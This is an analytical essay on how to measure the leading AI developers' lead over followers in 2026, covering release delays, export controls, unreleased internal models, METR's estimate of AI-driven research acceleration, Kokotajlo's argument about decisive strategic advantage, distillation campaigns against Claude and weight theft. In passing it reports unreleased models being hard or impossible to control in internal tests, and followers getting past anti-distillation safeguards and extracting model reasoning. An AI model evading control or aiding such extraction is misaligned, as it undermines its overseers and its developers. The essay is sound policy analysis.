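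Competition usually shortens the delay before release, since a company that waits loses customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe. But a developer may keep a model in-house so that rivals can't learn from its outputs. Fable 5's safeguards include filters against distillation and against using the model to develop competing frontier models.

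In 2026 the US government became another cause of delay. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Bove (2026) reported Fable 5's return the next day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

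The order also applied to foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States, until the June 26 exemption covered them. Unlike an ordinary release delay, an order that shuts part of the leader's staff out of its best model can slow the leader's own research, so it can reduce the internal lead as well as hide it.

OpenAI's delay was milder. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* dates the public launch to July 9. Kimi K3 came out a week after that launch but 20 days after the limited release, so the government's request made the American lead look 13 days shorter.

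More delays of this kind are likely. A June executive order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models are covered. If the review delays American models by 30 days but doesn't delay Chinese ones, published lags will be a month too short. The effect will be smaller if companies do their own testing during those 30 days.

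### Models that stay inside

A lag based on release dates can't account for unreleased models. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no plans to release it. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

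By November the gap between unreleased and public models had apparently grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models at both as far more powerful than the public ones, and hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. In response, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

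Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

On November 30, Anthropic announced several delays that affect its lead in different ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps toward rules he wants for the whole industry.

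- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, get better. Staff can go on using the models, so the internal lead remains while the release delay grows by a day every day.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic had the capability during that time but got less research out of it.
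- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This uses up part of the lead itself, because the next model will exist later than it otherwise would have.

Some of the coverage treated these as the same. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The difference matters a lot for measuring the lead, because a follower that matches Anthropic's last public model during the release pause will seem to have caught up, although Anthropic's researchers may be working with something much better.

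scaling01 suspected in July that this was already happening. On this view, K3 looked so close because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models while the legal situation was uncertain. scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 had already finished training. If so, OpenAI kept it in-house for at least six weeks, since at the beginning of September the company was still promising to release it soon.

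Unreleased models also affect the catch-up time, which should be measured to the leader's best model, released or not. Suppose the leader's internal model is five ECI points above its public one. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, those five points add more than four months to the catch-up time. If Moonshot has an unreleased model two points better than K3, the catch-up time falls by almost two months.

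### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from developers' disclosures, which usually come late. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview in February, but the most capable model in the risk report Anthropic published that month was Opus 4.6. Outsiders learned the internal date six weeks later from the system card. Anthropic chose to include that date, and outsiders would have to guess the equivalent date for a rival that publishes nothing similar.

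Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and have nearly the same access as its employees. They can learn sooner than the public when a model entered internal use, how widely staff use it and whether a pause is real, but the public still depends on what they are free to publish. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR has also used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

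California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Amodei wants federal legislation to go further. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments for internal training runs, independent audits and embedded evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If these assessments had to include dates and test scores, officials could calculate one American company's internal lead over another. Rules that covered only released models would miss the part of the lead that comes from unreleased ones, which is now the hardest part to see.

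Without such access, outsiders can't easily tell a pause from ordinary scheduling. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news to a forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of training. Another answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. That may be true, but it's a weak check to rely on in a race. Some of the steps Amodei announced would be hard to fake, such as moving more than 100 people from the teams that build models to safety and security work.

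### An internal date is only a rough marker

Even with full access, it isn't obvious when a developer first "has" a capability, because developers save snapshots of a model throughout training. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, but nearly all the published test results come from the final snapshot. scaling01 notes that the two may not be the same model. If the early version was much weaker, Anthropic reached the published scores sometime in March or April, and 42 days overstates the delay.

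The problem is worse for a rival's unfinished model. A model straight out of pretraining may do badly on tests that it will pass after a few weeks of reinforcement learning, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests. It may also do badly because nobody has yet found the right instructions and tools for it. A leader that obtained and tested a rival's checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training) would therefore probably underestimate the rival. A leaked report from the rival's staff could instead lead it to overestimate the rival. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, some people at Anthropic credited it with major research contributions of its own, but those claims did not hold up on closer inspection.

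How widely staff use the model also matters, because ten safety testers do not speed up a company's research the way a thousand engineers do. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry. Under such a rule, a model could exist for months before it helped extend its developer's lead. The first internal use is the relevant date for the risk of losing control, but the speed of research depends on when researchers start using the model extensively.

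### The follower's hidden models

A leader can look up most of these dates for its own models. It can also test its best checkpoint with the best tools available, though its tests may no longer be hard enough. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The leader knows much less about the follower. It can test the follower's released models, but has to guess the follower's release delay and the strength of any unreleased models.

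In the example with a release lag of five months, the leader knows that its own delay was 3.5 months. If the follower's delay could be anything from zero to four months, the internal lag is between 4.5 and 8.5 months. Chinese developers probably release quickly, because they do less safety testing and a strong open model brings them attention. That would put the true lag near the top of the range. But a follower can start holding models back for longer without telling anyone, and it has the most reason to do so when a new model is unusually good.

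Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Adding the 2.5 months from the example to the measured Chinese lags of four to eight months gives about 6.5 to 10.5 months, which fits his range. The match is weak evidence because his figure is an upper limit and the 3.5-month delay may be unusually long. Among American companies, an uncertainty of two or three months in the follower's delay is as large as the whole lead.

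Embedded evaluators could reduce that uncertainty among US companies if the same evaluators worked in several of them. Amodei notes that a White House agreement on superintelligence already recommends that the whole industry take steps like Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators would not help with a Chinese follower. A leader deciding how long it can safely pause should assume that such a follower delays its releases for as long as the leader does, and is already running a better model than its last public one.

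## How faster AI research enlarges a fixed calendar lead

If two developers stay six months apart and both advance at a steady pace, the capability gap between them stays the same. Once AI does part of the research and progress speeds up, the gap can grow to several times its old size while the lead remains six months, or the lead can shrink to a few weeks while the gap stays the same. The outcome depends on when the speed-up reaches the follower.

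### Adding up the pace

Suppose the follower retraces the leader's path τ months later, so that F(t) = L(t − τ). The capability gap is then everything the leader has gained in the last τ months. If v(s) is the pace of progress at time s, in points a month,

gap(t) = L(t) − L(t − τ) = ∫ v(s) ds, from s = t − τ to s = t

On a graph of pace against time, the gap is the area under the curve over the last τ months. If the pace is steady, the area is a rectangle. At 1.25 ECI points a month, which is close to the leading ECI score's recent pace, a six-month lead is a gap of 7.5 points.

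Now suppose the pace is 1.25 points a month today and doubles every six months. It was only half as high six months ago, so the gap is smaller than 7.5 points. With s in months from today, v(s) = 1.25 × 2^(s/6), and the integral gives

gap today = 1.25 × (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/2) ≈ 5.4 points

A year from now the pace will have doubled twice, to 5 points a month. The pace throughout the preceding six months will also be four times what it was a year earlier, so the gap will be four times as large, at 21.6 points. The calendar lead will not have changed, since the follower will still reach every level six months after the leader.

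If each five-point gain still doubles METR's time horizon at much higher scores, a 5.4-point lead today means the leader's models can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower's can. A year later, the 21.6-point lead means they can handle tasks about 20 times as long.

Doubling every six months is an illustrative assumption. If the pace doubled once a year instead, the gap would grow from 6.3 to 12.7 points.

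### Kokotajlo's two cars

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI transformed the economy gradually. He assumed that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, a forecast he had heard from Paul Christiano.

His argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of modern planes could beat planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes only 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length might be decisive. He thought technology companies often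 had leads that long.

People often objected that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations is ahead, even if it produces only a small part of the world's innovations. It also innovates a little faster than its rivals, so its advantage grows. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and he expected investors to support AI companies for years without forcing them to sell their secrets. He put the chance that one project would get a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

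His conversion of six months into years of historical progress looks too generous. In his scenario, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equal 5 to 50 years, and most of that range falls short of the 30 years he needs.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had shown that the leader's stock of hoarded ideas would grow, and concluded from this that its lead in years would last. But if everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

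He illustrates the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a highway on-ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. This is the integral relation with τ equal to three seconds. The analogy describes projects that keep all their ideas to themselves and build only on their own work.

Real projects also build on what others publish. Kokotajlo supposes that the leading project gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public discoveries and discovers the rest itself. This is like a strong wind that blows on both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal because the second car covers that distance much faster.

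In numbers, suppose a leader has a private stock of methods worth six months at today's pace, or 7.5 points. Then the pace rises tenfold, to 12.5 points a month, and all the additional progress comes from discoveries that both developers can use at once. The leader is still 7.5 points ahead, but

calendar lead = private stock / pace = 7.5 / 12.5 = 0.6 months

The six months have become 18 days, although the leader has lost none of its secrets.

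Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that an AI project could plausibly start with such a lead. He also thought a single corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start.

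A reader asked whether the power to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky." For a leader that wants time to make its systems safe, the calendar lead matters more, because even a large stock of secret methods leaves little time for safety work if the rival will have equivalent ones in 18 days.

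### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses than at a stated baseline because AI does part of the research. The best public evidence on its size is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

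METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked to, but it had their scores and dates. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated these models by the day most employees got access. The results therefore include progress that release dates would not show.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows it rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

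That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

It is also uncertain whether progress jumped once or also sped up afterward. Judging by public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could be a single jump, with the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Unlike a jump, which enlarges the gap once, a faster pace increases the amount of progress in every later month of the lead.

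METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

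Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. If so, the redacted material is part of the company's private knowledge, and publishing it would have shortened its lead.

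The public also learned about the speed-up late. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

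Another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up leaves little room for AI's contribution. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024 that now covers METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR's redacted evidence may counter this objection, but the public data do not. If the objection is right, doubling the pace again would require another invention.

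### From twice the pace to an automated researcher

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo, accept METR's judgment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4 percent. The speedup is also five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario.

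They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating AI's research taste linearly gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that Anthropic's staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The median is February 2027 among the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate.

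Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. If they are right about 2027, though, the assumption that the pace doubles every six months may be an underestimate.

### Will compute limit the speed-up?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

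Growth in training compute has not sped up, so any speedup in effective compute has to come from efficiency. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency used to grow 10-fold, doubling the pace of effective compute growth requires efficiency to improve 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Finding more efficient methods takes both research labor and compute for experiments. In Cotra's model the two matter equally, so if only labor increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. A 2-fold to 3-fold speed-up therefore takes a 4-fold to 9-fold increase in labor. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the estimate to about 10-fold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 12-fold in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as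 very loose evidence.

The same calculation shows why the speed-up might level off. If labor and experiments matter equally and experiment compute stays fixed, each further doubling in the growth of efficiency requires four times as much labor. O’Shei (2026) explains in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that an engineering team with AI can write scripts and fix failures in hours instead of days, but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and colleagues assume the strictest version of this view in their model, where extra labor adds almost nothing without more compute.

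Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that this strict version has already failed. Research labor grew much faster and compute growth did not accelerate, yet progress still ran about twice as fast. He thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and says this was always the more plausible form of the argument. He also mentions that many efficiency gains may appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch to Transformers. In that case, adding researchers, human or AI, would achieve little without larger runs.

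How much the doubling proves depends on how much compute Anthropic spent on experiments, which is separate from the compute in its final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

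software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

For efficiency to improve 2.7 times as fast, labor would have to increase about 6-fold if research compute stayed on its old trend, but only about 3.4-fold if research compute rose to twice that trend. Tadepalli calculates that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent, compared with METR's figure of 80 percent. If he is right, Davidson's reply is much weaker, because labor did not produce the doubling by itself.

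*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available evidence against an early limit, because METR saw the internal data. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a limit could still come soon after that year.

The public evidence is therefore stronger for a faster pace at Anthropic than for a pace that keeps doubling. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson is still unsure whether it will compound, but he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't. A lead that stayed at six months would then contain two to three times as much progress.

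### When the speed-up reaches the follower

This example replaces the invented figures with METR's. Suppose the leader and follower are six months apart and both gain 15 points a year. The leader's pace then jumps to 29 points a year. The table shows their positions one year after the jump.

| When the follower speeds up | Capability gap | Backward-looking lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 7.5 points | 3.1 months | 3.1 months |
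| Six months after the leader | 14.5 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Not at all | 21.5 points | 8.9 months | 17.2 months |

If the leader and the follower speed up on the same day, as in Kokotajlo's wind analogy, the leader's lead time is cut almost in half. If the follower speeds up six months after the leader, the gap in calendar time stays the same. If the follower never speeds up, it falls further behind by every measure, and the published lag of nine months greatly understates how long it would need to catch up.

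A speed-up is shared if it comes from published research or AI tools that rivals can buy, and private if it comes from models that only the leader's staff can use. Anthropic's decision to hold back new frontier models therefore makes its speed-up more private, and so do the filters meant to stop customers from using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models.

So far the speed-up looks uneven. Anthropic was improving almost twice as fast as Moonshot, according to scaling01's July estimates. METR's lower ratio for all developers together also suggests that others have sped up less. But METR says the lower ratio could instead mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

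Followers may still get the same speed-up later. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got it about a year after OpenAI. A follower with good AI researchers but few chips might get only part of the speed-up, since it would take longer to test its ideas. It might also copy methods it could not have found itself.

Even within one company, a fixed gap in scores equals less time when progress is faster. In METR's data, dprkay noticed two unreleased models that scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. That gap equals three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, but would have equaled almost six at the old pace.

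### Whether safety work keeps up

A month of lead now contains more change in capability than it used to, and also more research labor. For safety, its value depends on how much of that labor goes into safety work and how much AI helps there. Let k be the speed-up of capability progress and s the speed-up of safety research. Measured in months of unassisted work,

safety work = calendar lead × s

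If the calendar lead stays at six months, AI can only increase the amount of safety research the leader can do in that time. If AI makes safety research s times faster, and s is 2, the leader can do 12 months' worth at the old pace before the follower reaches the leader's present level. If the lead is instead a fixed stock of private advances that would take the follower six months to match at the old pace, then making AI research k times faster shrinks the calendar lead to 6/k months, which allows 6 × s/k months' worth of safety research. When k is 10, the leader has 18 days. That is enough for six months' worth of safety research if safety research also runs ten times faster, but only about five weeks' worth if it runs twice as fast.

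A leader that keeps advancing with a steady six-month lead has a related problem. With k equal to 10 and s equal to 2, it does twice as much safety research each month, but its systems change ten times as much, so it does only a fifth as much safety research per point of new capability. Slowing down would restore the balance but use up part of the lead.

Safety research will probably speed up less, because computers can't score much of it and people still have to check the AIs' work.

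Limits on compute could have the opposite effect. By the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labor with no additional research compute makes software progress only 3.5 times as fast. A safety project that needs few experiments could get closer to the full tenfold gain. If compute becomes the bottleneck for capability research, this kind of safety research could catch up, unless the people who review it become its bottleneck.

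Nobody seems to have published an estimate of s to compare with METR's estimate of k. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore have a rough idea of how fast capability work is speeding up at one company, but almost no idea whether safety work there is keeping pace.

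Some safety measures take a fixed number of days. During METR's eleven weeks of work, a developer gaining 29 points a year advances by about six points, compared with about three at the old pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research covers about one point of progress today, but would cover almost six at ten times the old pace. As the pace rises, each outside assessment describes a model further behind the one in use. Outside evaluators would have to work faster or start earlier to give a warning while the leader still has time to act on it.

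## How followers close the gap

A research speed-up increases the leader's advantage only until followers get it too. Followers make progress through their own research and through what they get from the leader, such as published methods, former employees, its models' answers or stolen files. These sources differ in how fast they work and in which part of the lead they reduce.

### Papers, people and proof that it can be done

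Published research gives everyone the same methods. It leaves the ratio of effective compute between the leader and its followers unchanged but shortens the lead in months, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy.

Staff who leave the leader for a follower bring unpublished methods with them, which reduces the leader's efficiency advantage. Epoch AI doubts that this helps much when a developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute. Researchers move in both directions, and the leaders pay better, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Economists have found that when other firms in a field do 10 percent more research, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a loose proxy, but Epoch AI thinks an effect of that size can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that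 understood a new method at once would need a new training run to use it, which might take three months.

A follower can also benefit just from learning that something is possible, because it can then focus on an approach it knows will work. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the program's design built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and probably used about half the training compute. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

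Announcing an achievement doesn't change the capability gap, but it shortens the time rivals need to catch up. A leader can prevent this only by keeping the achievement secret. When Anthropic's mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model, rivals learned that AI could help with such a proof, even though they had no access to the model.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, the follower sends many questions to a released model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, because the follower's model can learn the method as well as the result. The follower doesn't need the leader's code or weights, and sometimes needs little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who turned about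 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

How much of the gap distillation closes depends on the test. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 in science. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts. The gap in benchmark scores can therefore shrink more than the gap in general ability, particularly if the benchmarks cover the skills the follower copied.

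Even with good answers to copy, followers still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, as Epoch AI points out.

A follower can distill only models that it can query. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Distillation therefore reduces the leader's advantage in released models but not in unreleased ones, and the longer the leader delays a release, the later followers can start copying the model.

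### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Yusuf Mahmood testified at a House hearing that OpenAI, also in February, sent Congress a memo accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported a letter to US senators about another 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had increased its count for Alibaba several times over.

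| Developer | Date of Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | more than 13 million |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | June 2026 | nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba (May to July) | September 2026 | more than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts should not be added together. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. The think tank SCSP cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the earlier counts.

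If they are right, the scale differs widely between companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have got 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, too few to explain much of its progress, though it may have taken more from other companies' models.

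When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling frontier AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) goes through their evidence. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knew about it, but present no direct evidence that the government ordered it.

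The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for almost three weeks, so the model was available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot also had to get past the model's filters against distillation. It could have used Fable 5 to improve K3 late in training, but Fable 5 can hardly account for most of K3's ability. Moonshot had longer to learn from older Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also list.

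None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. In July, Chinese regulators had told American officials that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

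Followers can use a leader's model to help with their research, as well as copying its answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop training environments and research new model designs. This gives a follower part of the leader's research speed-up, so it can improve faster even in areas where it copies nothing.

### What the crackdown has achieved

American companies now try to detect and block distillers. The agencies recommend going further and giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. But blocking accounts has a limited effect. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. Another Chinese developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Many of these companies buy access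 through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Lawfare points out that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists pay for these services too, so the intermediaries don't depend on AI developers for business.

The best evidence that safeguards against distillation have an effect is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, about a month late, though new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power,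 but that would be an effect of the chip rules. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months behind combines the effects of the safeguards and the chip rules.

The formula for effective compute gives a rough estimate of how much distillation alone shortens a follower's lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by three to five months with distillation and seven to ten without it, so completely stopping distillation would add four or five months. This estimate is only as reliable as Epoch AI's guess about how much distillation helps. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for also requires closing the loopholes in chip controls.

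### Stolen methods and stolen weights

A follower that steals a leader's algorithms gains the leader's efficiency but not its chips. If the follower stole every method from the leader with four times its compute and 1.5 times its efficiency, the ratio of effective compute would fall from six to four. At 12-fold annual growth, the lead would shrink from 8.7 months to 6.7 once the follower had trained a model with those methods. The loss could be much larger if the leader had a secret as important as reasoning models. At the same growth rate, a ninefold gain in efficiency adds more than ten months to a lead.

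Stealing the leader's weights closes the gap faster, because the follower doesn't have to train anything. On the day it gets the model running, the capability gap, the lag and the catch-up time all fall to zero. This holds even for an unreleased model, so a leader with a long release delay can lose more than its public lead. The thief can also remove the safeguards and distill the model more thoroughly than a customer could, because anyone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next word.

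The leader still has more computing power after a follower steals its model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. If China stole the best American model, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of it and use more compute to train the next one. China would catch up at first but fall behind again unless it kept stealing models or found better methods itself.

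There is much less public evidence about these thefts than about distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage among the sources of Chinese capability, along with researchers returning from the United States and training environments bought from American suppliers. They prioritize distillation because it may have a large influence and is relatively easy to fix.

### Chinese developers' own methods

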